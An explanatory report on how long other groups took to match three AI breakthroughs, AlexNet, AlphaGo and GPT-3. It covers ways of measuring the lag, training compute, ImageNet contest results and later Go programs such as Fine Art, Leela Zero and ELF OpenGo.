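# How quickly other groups match a resource-enabled AI breakthrough, and what the delay shows

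## What counts as matching an AI breakthrough, and how is the delay measured?

Some AI advances happen when a research group puts existing computing power or data to a new use. The time other groups then need to match the result is called the replication lag. AI policy analysts study these lags because they bear on how long a leading developer can stay ahead and how many rivals it will have. The measured lag depends on what counts as a match and which dates the analyst chooses, and for a single breakthrough it can differ by more than a year.

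Most of the evidence comes from three cases. The first is AlexNet, an image-recognition network built at the University of Toronto in 2012. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that they trained it to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 classes. Its five best guesses for a test image left out the right label 18.9% of the time, a considerably lower error rate than earlier systems had managed. The second is AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. The third is GPT-3, a language model from May 2020. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and the American company OpenAI trained this one on a larger scale than anyone had tried before. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Language Models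 are Few-Shot Learners* that it could do many new tasks after reading a handful of examples.

### Resource stocks and overhangs

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce those errors. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which Brown and colleagues say is ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model (one that uses all its parameters on every input).

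The total arithmetic that training takes is the training compute. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, or in chip-days, the number of processors multiplied by the days they run. For a model like GPT-3 a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The six stands for two operations per parameter as the text passes forward through the network and four as the correction passes back. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, give GPT-3's training run as 300 billion tokens, so the formula yields about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. To turn that into chip-days one needs the speed of a chip. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, who built a model of the same size at Meta, the owner of Facebook, got at best 147 trillion operations a second out of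 each of their 992 Nvidia processors. At that speed the calculation takes about 25,000 chip-days, or 25 days on all 992 chips if nothing breaks.

The resource stock is the computing power, data and software tools available at a given time to train an AI system. An overhang exists when the stock is large enough for a big advance but nobody has yet used it for one. The usual example is AlexNet, which ran on two graphics cards of a kind sold for video games. Some commentators saw GPT-3 similarly. The essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes it as the largest neural network yet trained, by more than a factor of ten, but attributes its new abilities to a scale that was trivial by global standards.

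A developer can publish a model's trained parameters, also called weights, or keep them private. An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and the code. Outsiders can then run the model on their own machines, examine it and train it further. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, so customers send text to the company's servers through a programming interface (an API) and receive text back.

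### From delay to resources

The delay in matching a breakthrough can indicate how many groups already had the resources for it. To match it, a group needs chips, data, tools and people who can use them, and it needs to know that a particular way of using them works. Rivals may lack that knowledge before the leader publishes, but afterwards anyone can read it. So if many groups already had the resources, many should match the result soon after the method becomes public, within roughly the time building and training take. If only one or two groups match it, and late, the resources were presumably scarce, and the others were still raising money for chips or looking for engineers.

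On this reasoning, the numbers that matter are how soon the first match came and how many groups had matched the breakthrough after a year or two. The inference may not hold in practice, since a group may own all the chips it needs and have no interest in the problem.

### Matching, replicating and emulating

A group matches a breakthrough when it reaches the leader's measured performance on the same test, by any method. It can rebuild the leader's system, build a different one that scores as well, or use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the leader's.

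Ben Cottier sorted the routes more finely in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study of GPT-3 and eight similar models for a research organisation. "Diffusion" is his word for the spread of models, code, datasets and ideas among the people and organisations that develop AI. He spent about 500 hours on the work and consulted about 30 specialists, and he warns that many of his estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten. He distinguishes four routes:

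- Open publication. The developers release the model or tool, or allow somebody else to. Other groups then have it without having built anything.
- Replication. A group trains a model from random starting values, with an architecture (the layout of the network) identical to that of an existing model, and its performance differs from the original's by no more than 2% on the same benchmarks, or standard tests.
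- Incremental research. A group makes a relatively small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result.
- Multiple discovery. Two groups arrive at the same idea or result independently, so the later one owes nothing to the earlier one's publication.

Cottier left out leaks and espionage, which did not seem to have played a part so far. He also doubted that independent discovery had mattered much for GPT-3. He guessed that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, another group would have taken about six months to develop a model with GPT-3's abilities or to discover the regularities OpenAI had relied on in how language models improve with size. His 90% confidence interval was one to 18 months.

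Replication ordinarily means rebuilding the same design from scratch and getting about the same performance, which Cottier defines as within 2%. Emulation means building a similar system, with one's own changes, that performs as well or better. It corresponds to Cottier's incremental research when that research produces a finished model. Both count as matching a breakthrough. Downloading a model that the leader has published does not, because the group that downloads it hasn't achieved the result through its own work. A follower that publishes a matching model, however, makes it available to everyone else.

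The strict criterion excludes some of the strongest followers. Gopher, the language model that DeepMind built after GPT-3, has 280 billion parameters, and Rae and colleagues changed how the standard design rescales the network's internal signals and keeps track of word order. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Gopher is therefore an emulation. Even with an identical design, it would fail Cottier's test for replication, which excludes any model that differs from the original by more than 2%, including a better one.

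Cottier knew of only two groups that had explicitly set out to replicate GPT-3, and he judged that one of them, Meta, had succeeded with OPT-175B. Zhang and colleagues gave their model GPT-3's number of layers and parameters and largely kept its other settings. Over the 14 benchmarks for which both models had scores, Cottier found OPT-175B about 2% less accurate on average, which just meets his threshold. He admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and he chose it partly because Zhang and colleagues had described their model as "comparable" to GPT-3. He therefore judged OPT-175B by a standard based partly on its developers' own description. Results also varied considerably between tasks. When the models had to answer without worked examples, Zhang and colleagues found rough parity on ten of 16 tasks and lower scores for their own model on three, and the remaining comparisons were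 erratic.

### Starting and stopping the clock

The delay can be counted from when the leader first gets the result, announces it, publishes a paper explaining the method, or releases the code, which does not always happen. The leader may have the result in private for months before announcing it. Followers cannot respond to a result they have not heard of, which is a reason to count from the announcement or the paper when measuring how fast they worked. Measuring how far ahead the leader was means counting from the private result, though outsiders can usually only estimate its date. For Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine months. Both developers seemed to delay partly to put off wide access to a powerful model.

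Code makes a smaller difference, at least for groups with experienced engineers. Cottier's best guess is that the lack of open-source training code delayed Meta by two weeks. It delayed EleutherAI, the independent research collective behind the other attempt to replicate GPT-3, by about two months.

The end point of the delay is also a choice. The first-match lag ends when any other group matches the result, and the open-match lag ends when outsiders can download a matching model. Another option is to measure until a small team, such as a university group or a volunteer collective, matches the result, which better indicates when doing so became cheap and easy. Downloadable models also differ in who can get them. Meta released the smaller OPT models, up to 66 billion parameters, to everyone, but gave out the weights of OPT-175B only on request, to researchers in universities, government, civil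 society and industry. Cottier estimated that this gave between hundreds and thousands of people access to the model.

All of these lags measure the time taken to match the original breakthrough. But the leader keeps improving, and a follower may care more about how far it is behind the leader's newest system. For downloadable (open-weight) models, the running gap measures this distance as the number of months since the best closed model reached the best open-weight model's current score.

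Suppose a closed model scores 60 on some test in January 2023, a better closed model scores 75 in January 2024, and an open-weight model reaches 60 in July 2024. The open-match lag for the January 2023 model is then permanently 18 months. The running gap in July 2024 is also 18 months, but it grows by a month for every month in which no better open-weight model appears, reaching 20 months in September. If an open-weight model scores 75 in October, the gap falls to nine months. The running gap therefore depends on when it is measured, and two analysts who measure it a few weeks apart can correctly get quite different figures.

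### GPT-3 as a worked example

The GPT-3 paper appeared at the end of May 2020, and Cottier names DeepMind's Gopher as the first better model from another developer. Rae and colleagues date Gopher to December 2020 in their paper's model card (a standard summary of a model's origin and uses), which gives a first-match lag of seven months. Hardly anyone outside DeepMind could have known this at the time, because DeepMind did not announce Gopher until 8 December 2021, in *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), and it had no plans to release the model. The lag between the two papers is about 18 months. By then other companies had announced models of GPT-3's size, so a record based only on public announcements would not put Gopher first. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published around January 2020, and counting from then to the date on Gopher's card gives a lag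 of 11 months.

OPT-175B came out at the start of May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. This is the replication lag under Cottier's criterion, and also the open-match lag if weights available on request count as open. Under a stricter standard, the open-match lag had probably not ended by mid-November 2022, when Cottier was 90% confident that no model was both uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and available for anyone to download immediately. The lag to a small team had no known end date either. He was 85% confident that, as far as was publicly known, no university group, very small company or independent collective had produced a GPT-3-class model on its own in the two years after the GPT-3 paper. A lag that has not ended still gives a minimum for the delay.

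The delay of seven or 11 months measures OpenAI's lead over its nearest rival, while the 23-month delay measures how long university researchers had to wait to study the internals of such a model.

| Count starts | Count stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Date on Gopher's model card, December 2020 | 7 months |
| GPT-3 paper could have been ready, about January 2020 (estimate) | Date on Gopher's model card, December 2020 | about 11 months |
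| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Gopher made public, December 2021 | about 18 months |
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | OPT-175B, weights on request, May 2022 | 23 months |
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Match by a small team working alone | probably more than 24 months |
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Clearly better model that anyone can download at once | probably more than 29 months |

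## How quickly did other groups match AlexNet?

Eight teams beat AlexNet's best score at the next round of the contest, about 13 months after AlexNet won. Most were at universities, and at least three trained each of their networks on a single graphics card. The results are easier to compare than those for Go or GPT-3 because all the teams had the same training photographs and the organisers scored every entry on the same test.

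### The score to match

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs, which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website sorted into about 22,000 categories. In 2010 its makers began an annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. For the classification task, contestants trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 categories, then submitted its answers for test photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret.

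The program may give five labels for each test photograph, and the top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five are wrong. The organisers allow five guesses because they label only one object in each photograph. Their overview paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. The stricter top-1 error counts only the program's best guess.

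The Toronto team submitted two sets of answers in 2012 under the name SuperVision. ImageNet lists a top-5 error of 16.4% for the set that used only the supplied photographs and 15.3% for the set that also used extra ImageNet pictures. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team, had 26.2%.

Both Toronto entries averaged the predictions of several networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported an error of 18.2% for a single network and 16.4% for the average of five similar ones. They reached 15.3% by adding two networks first trained on the whole collection of 15 million photographs. The 18.9% in their original abstract is for images from the 2010 contest, which they used for most of their experiments. To match AlexNet, another group therefore needed an error of 18.2% with one network, 16.4% with several, or 15.3% with several networks and extra data.

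The other five teams in the 2012 classification task all used hand-designed features. Their programs followed fixed rules to describe small patches of each photograph, for example by edge direction or colour mix, and a fairly simple classifier then learned which descriptions went with which label. AlexNet, a convolutional network, applies small filters across the whole picture and learns from the training photographs what the filters should detect.

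### The 2013 contest

The organisers published the next results in November 2013 and held a workshop on them on 7 December (ImageNet, 2013). The classification data had not changed since 2012, so the two years' scores are directly comparable. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists 59 classification entries from 18 teams. The table gives each team's best entry.

| Team | Institution | Top-5 error | Method |
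|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | Start-up company | 11.7% (11.2% with extra data) | Several convolutional networks, averaged |
| NUS | National University of Singapore | 13.0% | Convolutional networks combined with the team's older system |
| ZF | New York University | 13.5% | Five convolutional networks, averaged |
| Andrew Howard | One-person consultancy | 13.6% | Convolutional networks working at several resolutions |
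| OverFeat | New York University | 14.2% | Seven convolutional networks, voting |
| UvA-Euvision | University of Amsterdam and a company | 14.3% | Several convolutional networks, combined |
| Adobe | Software company and University of Illinois | 15.2% | Six convolutional networks, averaged |
| VGG | University of Oxford | 15.2% | One convolutional network combined with a layered version of the older method |
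| CognitiveVision | Microsoft Research and Harbin Institute of Technology | 16.1% | Convolutional network trained on broad categories, then narrow ones |
| decaf | University of California, Berkeley | 19.2% | One convolutional network |
| IBM | Company and University of Illinois | 20.7% | Three convolutional networks combined with an older classifier |
| Deep Punx | Saint Petersburg State University | 20.9% | Several convolutional networks, averaged |
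| Minerva-MSRA | Microsoft Research and Chinese universities | 21.7% | One very large convolutional network |
| MIL | University of Tokyo | 24.4% | Hand-designed features |
| Orange | Telecoms company's Beijing laboratory and a Beijing university | 25.2% | One convolutional network |
| BUPT-Orange | The same two institutions | 25.2% | One convolutional network |
| Trimps-Soushen | Research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security | 26.2% | One convolutional network |
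| QuantumLeap | Self-employed entrant and a high-school student | 82.0% | Hand-designed features |

Sixteen of the 18 teams used convolutional networks, compared with one in six the year before. Of the 59 entries, 49 included a convolutional network and nine did not. The Amsterdam team did not state its method for the remaining entry, which ran on an iPhone.

Eight teams beat AlexNet's 15.3% error, some by tiny margins. The organisers estimated the uncertainty in each score by drawing random samples from the test photographs at least 20,000 times and recalculating the error. Their 99.9% confidence interval for AlexNet's score runs from 14.9% to 15.7%, so Adobe and Oxford, at 15.2%, were statistically tied with it, while the other six were clearly ahead. But AlexNet's 15.3% entry used extra training data, and all eight teams used only the supplied photographs. When trained on those photographs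 alone, AlexNet had an error of 16.4%. All eight teams were clearly ahead of that, and CognitiveVision was about level with it.

The eight teams amount to six independent groups if the three with overlapping members are counted as one. Matthew Zeiler was the only listed member of Clarifai and one of the two members of the ZF team at New York University. The other, Rob Fergus, was also on the OverFeat team.

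The organisers presented the 2012 results in October of that year, and Krizhevsky and colleagues published their paper in December. The first match therefore came about 13 months after the result, or 11 months after the paper. Both figures are upper limits because the contest was held only once a year, so a team that reached 15% in the spring of 2013 would have had no official score until November.

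Nearly all the matching systems emulated the Toronto design. Zeiler chose a better layout using a technique he had developed with Fergus to display what each part of a network responds to. Howard trained his networks on more varied versions of the photographs, and at test time he averaged their answers over different positions, scales and resolutions. The Singapore team combined its networks with the system it had used to win an earlier image-recognition contest, which had an error of 22.4% by itself. Single networks also improved. Clarifai's best had an error of 12.5%, OverFeat's 15.7% and Oxford's 17.7%, compared with 18.2% for Toronto's.

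### Training time and hardware

AlexNet took five to six days to train on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, or 10 to 12 chip-days for each network. The groups that followed needed about as many. Zeiler trained Clarifai's network, which had 65 million parameters to AlexNet's 60 million, for ten days on one Nvidia card. ZF reported more than a week on one card for each of its networks. The Amsterdam team reports on the UvA-Euvision page that it trained networks of 76 million parameters on a single card for 300 passes through the photographs, compared with about 90 for the Toronto team.

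Judged by the computing time of the final training runs, Toronto had no hardware advantage that would have taken a follower long to match. One Clarifai network, trained for about ten chip-days, had a lower error than the 15.3% that Toronto's seven networks reached together. By contrast, GPT-3's training run would have taken about 25,000 chip-days even at the best speed Meta got from its much faster chips in 2022. The comparison leaves out earlier experiments, which the teams did not report and which may have used more computing time than the final runs.

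Other groups could also get the training photographs at the same time as the Toronto group, because ImageNet (2012) released them on 16 June 2012 to anyone who registered.

Not every team with modest hardware did well, though. IBM trained for ten days on one card and had an error of 20.7%. The BUPT-Orange team in Beijing trained for a week on one card and had an error of 25.2%. The Trimps team, from the Chinese security ministry's institute, chose a smaller network of 35 million parameters for efficiency, trained it for two days and had an error of 26.2%.

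### DeCAF and the public code

One team set out to rebuild AlexNet rather than improve on it. In *DeCAF*, a Berkeley paper dated October 2013, Donahue, Jia and colleagues closely followed the Toronto design and training procedure. They wanted a trained network that other researchers could use for tasks with few training examples. When a network processes a photograph, each layer produces numbers called activations. Donahue and colleagues kept the network fixed and trained a simple classifier on the activations of its late layers. On Caltech-101, an older object-recognition test, this gave 86.9% accuracy with 30 training pictures per category, compared with 84.3% for the best earlier method.

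In the 2013 contest, the single network from Donahue and colleagues at Berkeley had a top-5 error of 19.2%, compared with 18.2% for the original. Their paper gives top-1 errors of 42.9% for their network and 40.7% for the original. It describes two differences in how they prepared the photographs. They squeezed each picture into a square, where the Toronto team had cropped it to keep the proportions, and they left out a step that randomly shifts the colours of the training pictures. Krizhevsky and colleagues had found that the colour step cut top-1 error by more than a percentage point, so the Berkeley team thought that leaving it out probably explained much of the gap. In their contest entry, they named the colour step as the only difference and attributed the whole one-point gap in top-5 error to it. The paper's explanation is the better one to rely on, because it is more cautious and also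 mentions the squeezed pictures.

By Cottier's 2% threshold, DeCAF counts as a replication on top-5 error, where it is one point off, but narrowly misses on top-1 error, where it is 2.2 points off. A team from the University of Illinois came closer. It trained a network of the Toronto design as a first step towards its entry in the object detection part of the 2013 contest, and reported 41% error on the 1,000 categories, which must be the top-1 figure. The replication lag was about ten months, counting from the Toronto paper.

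Krizhevsky and colleagues helped the groups that followed them by sharing their code. Their paper gave the web address where anyone could download cuda-convnet, their highly optimised software for training convolutional networks on graphics cards. Donahue and colleagues extended it to train DeCAF, the Trimps team also built on it, and the Singapore team thanked Krizhevsky for sharing "the core code".

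By the time of the 2013 results, the Berkeley team behind DeCAF had published its code and was promising to release the trained network soon. People who only wanted to use the network would not need a graphics card, because an ordinary eight-core computer could process about 40 pictures a second. Some trained network was already available by then, because NEC's American laboratory and the University of Missouri used an unnamed image classification model in the detection contest that they described as publicly available. The open-match lag for a single network was therefore probably about a year, though the quality of that first downloadable model is unknown.

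Caffe, the successor to DeCAF, came from the same laboratory and lead developer, Yangqing Jia. *Caffe* (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2014) describes a program for training and running convolutional networks, with a set of trained reference models and a licence that permits commercial use. The software was already in use when the paper appeared in August 2014, since entrants in that year's contest cite it with the date 2013. Oxford built its 2014 entry on Caffe, and so did teams from KAIST in South Korea and Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic.

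### The spread among followers

The 16 teams with convolutional networks had error rates between 11.2% and 26.2%, although all of them could read the same paper and download the same code. Six had error rates above 20%. Trimps, which placed last of the 16, did no better than the Tokyo team had a year earlier with hand-designed features.

The Toronto paper suggests how this could happen. Much of AlexNet's performance came from small refinements. Widening the layers cut the top-5 error by 1.2 points, and rescaling neighbouring signals cut it by another 1.2. Averaging the answers for ten differently cropped versions of each test picture cut it by 1.3 points, and averaging five networks cut it by 1.8. The team also needed ways to stop the network from memorising its training pictures, such as dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step. A group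 that got several of these details slightly wrong could end up five points behind without making an obvious mistake.

Minerva-MSRA is the clearest case of a team with ample resources that fell short. Its members, most of them affiliated with Microsoft Research, had built their own training software, which they said ran 30% to 40% faster than cuda-convnet on a single card. They tried networks of up to about 120 million parameters, twice as many as AlexNet, and replaced some of AlexNet's components with newer ones. Their best error was 21.7%. Two of the team's members, Kuiyuan Yang and Yalong Bai, also belonged to CognitiveVision, which had 16.1%, so the gap between the two Microsoft entries probably reflects system details and tuning time more than the researchers' general ability.

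Low scores do not always mean a lack of skill. The Berkeley team wanted a faithful reference version and submitted one network without averaging, and Trimps deliberately chose a small network. Still, know-how clearly mattered. BUPT-Orange listed almost the same sequence of layers as AlexNet, a similar rescaling step and altered copies of the test pictures, but its error was seven points higher than that of a single Toronto network.

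Two teams had to learn the method almost from scratch. Oxford and Amsterdam both used hand-designed features in the 2012 contest. A year later, Oxford had cut its error from 27.0% to 15.2%, and Amsterdam from 29.6% to 14.3%. A team with several members of Tokyo's 2012 runner-up kept using hand-designed features and only reduced the error from 26.2% to 24.4%. Unlike Oxford and Amsterdam, New York University already had experience with the method, because Yann LeCun, a member of its OverFeat team, had worked on convolutional networks since the 1980s.

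The share of 2013 entrants that matched AlexNet, eight of 18, is probably higher than the share among all groups with a graphics card and an interest in images, because entrants had chosen to work on this problem and thought their results good enough to submit. In 2012, ImageNet counted 107 registrations but only 30 submissions, and nothing is known about what the others tried. The contest does record weak results, which research papers seldom do, but it can miss strong groups. Google did not enter until 2014, so the results do not show when it first matched AlexNet internally.

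### The 2014 contest

By the 2014 contest, less than two years after AlexNet's win, almost all of the 36 teams across all tasks used convolutional networks. According to ImageNet, Google won the classification task with an error of 6.7%, a little over half of Clarifai's figure on the supplied photographs the year before. Oxford had 7.3%, and Microsoft Research and Andrew Howard had 8.1% each. Of the 25 classification teams, 16 did better than AlexNet's 15.3%, and all but one had an error below 19%.

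Howard again worked alone. He trained his main network for more than six weeks on one GTX Titan card, still using cuda-convnet, and then saved time by retraining copies of it for other resolutions. Computing power was starting to matter more, since his network took several times as long to train as AlexNet had, but one person with one card could still come within 1.5 points of Google. The Brno team trained 17 networks on a computing cluster and had an error of 17.6%.

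Most of the groups that trailed in 2013 had caught up. Trimps cut its error from 26.2% to 11.5%, using some extra photographs, and the Orange laboratory and its university partner cut theirs from 25.2% to 15.2% on the supplied data. The Tokyo group had added convolutional networks to its older method, and its error fell to 18.3%, about the same as a single AlexNet's in 2012.

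## How quickly did other groups match AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero?

The Chinese internet company Tencent matched the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in about a year, roughly the time rivals took to match AlexNet. By then DeepMind had a much stronger version. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a simpler design that learned without any human games. Within seven months, three other groups had built strong programs from that description and released them for anyone to download. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero were separate breakthroughs, so each lag is measured from a different date.

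It is harder to tell whether other groups matched AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero than it was for ImageNet. DeepMind didn't release either program or enter them in contests with other programs, so outsiders could only compare results against human players and against each other.

### How AlphaGo worked

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. There are usually more than a hundred possible moves, far too many for a program to check every continuation. The best programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a tree of possible continuations and records how often each has led to a win. In each round, the program follows promising moves to a position it has not examined before and finishes the game from there with quick, crude moves (a rollout). It then updates the records along the path. After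 thousands of rounds, it plays the move it has explored most.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo added two kinds of neural network to this search. Policy networks direct the search towards sensible moves, and value networks estimate who is winning without playing the game out. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on thousands of games between humans, then had it play against itself to improve its choice of moves and learn to judge positions. The paper appeared on 27 January 2016, about six weeks before the match with Lee Sedol.

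### Darkforest

Facebook researchers had been developing their own Go program, Darkforest, since May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes a 12-layer convolutional network trained on records of human games to predict the next three moves. One collection had about 170,000 games from KGS, a public Go server, and another had about 80,000. Training took around two weeks on four graphics processors (GPUs) in a single machine, or about 56 chip-days.

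Facebook had kept up in predicting moves. Its network predicted the next human move 57.1% of the time, compared with 55.2% for an earlier network by four AlphaGo researchers. With tree search added, Facebook's program, Darkforest, ranked 5 dan on the KGS Go server, where amateur dan grades run from 1 to 7 and professionals have a separate scale above them. It came third in a KGS tournament in January 2016 and second in that year's UEC Cup, an annual contest for Go programs in Tokyo.

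Facebook started early, but its program Darkforest did not match AlphaGo. Tian and Zhu considered Darkforest level with the best other programs of the time, such as Crazy Stone. A chart in Silver and Hassabis (2017), *AlphaGo Zero*, puts Crazy Stone at about 1,900 Elo points and the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 at about 3,100. A 400-point Elo lead means odds of ten to one in a single game, so a 1,200-point lead means odds of about a thousand to one. Darkforest had no value network and relied on rollouts to judge positions, which probably explains part of the gap. AlphaGo also used far more hardware in play, with 176 GPUs against Fan Hui.

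### Fine Art

Tencent started later but made more progress. On 28 January 2016, the day after the AlphaGo paper appeared, a Tencent vice-president messaged the engineer Liu Yongsheng to ask if he could build a Go program. Liu knew little about the subject and asked for time to read about it. Synced, a technology news site, published an account of what followed, with dates.

| Date | Fine Art's progress | Months since the AlphaGo paper |
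|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2016 | First demonstration, at intermediate amateur level | 1 |
| End of June 2016 | Stronger than amateur 6 dan | 5 |
| 23 August 2016 | First win over a professional | 7 |
| 2 November 2016 | Beats the world champion Jiang Weijie | 9 |
| 19 November 2016 | One win and one loss against Ke Jie, the top Chinese player | 10 |
| 28 November 2016 | Five wins and one loss against Park Junghwan, South Korea's top player | 10 |
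| From 14 February 2017 | Wins about 90% of games against national and world champions | 12½ |
| 19 March 2017 | Wins the UEC Cup | nearly 14 |

Fine Art emulated AlphaGo. Liu said its overall design more or less followed the AlphaGo paper, with a policy network, a value network and tree search, and that his team had added its own methods for producing better self-play games. Thirteen people worked on it, about half of them on the algorithm. They had a professional player as a training partner and a steady supply of strong opponents on Fox Go, Tencent's Go website. Liu valued these opponents mainly because they exposed weaknesses the team could no longer find by itself.

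When Fine Art matched AlphaGo depends on how much evidence one requires. Its results against Park in November were about as good as AlphaGo's 4–1 against Lee Sedol. By that measure, the lag would be ten months from the AlphaGo paper or a little over eight from the Lee Sedol match. But Fine Art played Park only six times, and it had lost 128 of its 534 games on Fox Go by 9 March 2017. Its 90% record from mid-February is firmer evidence, and gives a lag of about 12½ months from the paper or 11 from the match. These comparisons are not like-for-like, because Fine Art's opponents were playing online rather than in a formal match.

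Liu also said that Fine Art played on less hardware than DeepMind had published for AlphaGo, and that a single-machine version was not far behind the full one. He gave no numbers. If he was right, Tencent did not need unusual resources to run Fine Art in games, though training it also drew on the company's cloud computers.

DeepZenGo, a Japanese program, was close behind Fine Art, losing to it in the UEC final. Its developers had won the contest three times with an older version and added neural networks in the year after AlphaGo. Liu said that DeepZenGo too had a high win rate against professionals and that the first 100 moves of both its games against Fine Art were even. Crazy Stone, a French program, had also added neural networks. So both experienced Go programmers and a large company new to the game could adopt the published method within a year.

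### AlphaGo Master

DeepMind had a new version before any of these programs caught up. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, AlphaGo Master played 60 online games against top professionals. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, it ran on one machine with four TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. The technology writer Sheila Yu says it won all 60 games. A program that won 90% of its games, as Fine Art did a few weeks later, would have about one chance in 550 of winning 60 in a row.

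Silver and Hassabis rate Master about 1,000 Elo points above the version that beat Lee Sedol. Elo ratings can exaggerate progress when a program mostly plays earlier versions of itself, but the games against humans also show a large improvement. By the time Fine Art matched the AlphaGo of March 2016, DeepMind had already surpassed that version by a wide margin.

Outsiders could not measure how long they took to match Master, because DeepMind declined an invitation to the 2017 UEC Cup and retired AlphaGo from competition after Master beat Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. American Go E-Journal's *Golaxy, ELF OpenGo and Fine Art carry on AlphaGo's pioneering work* (2018) reported that Golaxy, another Chinese program, had also beaten Ke Jie, and that its chairman claimed it could reach AlphaGo's level from far fewer games. Beating the same human does not show that two programs are equally strong, because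 both may be much stronger than he is.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. It began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. One network both chose moves and judged positions, and the program no longer used rollouts. Its only input was the position of the stones, whereas earlier versions also received some hand-designed features.

The program searches before every move. At each step of the search it explores the move with the highest score, where

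score = V + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

V is the average value of the positions the search has reached through this move, and P is the probability the network gives the move. N is the number of times the search has explored any move from this position, and n is the number of times it has explored this move. The second part of the score is large for moves that have a high P but that the search has rarely explored. The constant c sets how much weight such moves get.

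Once the game is over, the training software adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p.

The first term is small when the network's forecast v is close to the actual result z. The second is small when the network's move probabilities p are close to π, the share of the search that went to each move. The full formula also has a small penalty for large parameters. Searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network does by itself, so the network improves by copying the search, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

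After three days of self-play training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The training took 4.9 million games, according to *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, a set of slides by the Facebook researcher Yuandong Tian. A larger network trained for 40 days and 29 million games beat Master 89–11.

In December 2017 DeepMind published AlphaZero, which uses nearly the same method for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaGo Zero periodically tested each new network against the best one so far and kept the winner. AlphaZero dropped the test and always generated games with the newest network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

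Groups trying to match AlphaGo Zero no longer needed a collection of human games, because the program generated its own training data. Generating that data took a great deal of computing power.

### Leela Zero and PhoenixGo

The first public effort came from one person, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, an electronics engineer who barely played Go. Shine's *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul* describes how he wrote a fairly faithful version of AlphaGo Zero and estimated that his own hardware would need 1,700 years to train it to a similar level. That figure corresponds to 29 million games of about 200 moves each, at a little over nine seconds a move.

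Pascutto therefore published the program, Leela Zero, and asked for help. From 10 November 2017, about three weeks after DeepMind's announcement, volunteers ran self-play games on their own computers and sent in the results. About 500 people connected each day. Pascutto thought the project was still several hundred times slower than DeepMind's chips. Even so, after four months Leela Zero was beating strong professionals, although it made some very amateurish mistakes.

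Engineers at Tencent's WeChat who normally worked on machine translation built PhoenixGo. TechNode (2018) reports that they trained it on spare WeChat server capacity and made the training more efficient. PhoenixGo began playing on Fox Go in January 2018. In April it won 200 games in a row and, at the end of the month, an international tournament for Go programs in Fuzhou. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* reports that it beat both Leela Zero and Tencent's own Fine Art there. In May its developers released the code and a trained model, which could play at professional level on one GPU.

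### ELF OpenGo

The best-documented match is ELF OpenGo, from Facebook's AI laboratory. In *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, Tian and Zitnick (2018) say that the work began early in 2018. They released the code and trained model on 2 May that year. Tian had also led Darkforest, and his team reused Darkforest's software for handling the rules of Go.

Facebook tested a prototype of ELF OpenGo against four South Korean professionals ranked third, fifth, 23rd and 30th in the world. Each played five games, and the program won all 20. It ran on a single GPU with 50 seconds a move, while the players had unlimited time. The players received significant extra pay if they won (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019, *ELF OpenGo*). The program also beat the April 2018 version of Leela Zero by 980 games to 18, a lead of about 700 Elo points.

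The scores in the original announcement were 14–0 against the professionals and 198–2 against Leela Zero, and the team later played more games. Facebook had first reported 200–0 against Leela Zero, but reran the games after discovering that its set-up had given Leela Zero less time to think than intended. The correction hardly changed the result, but the error shows how easily a faulty test can favour the group running it.

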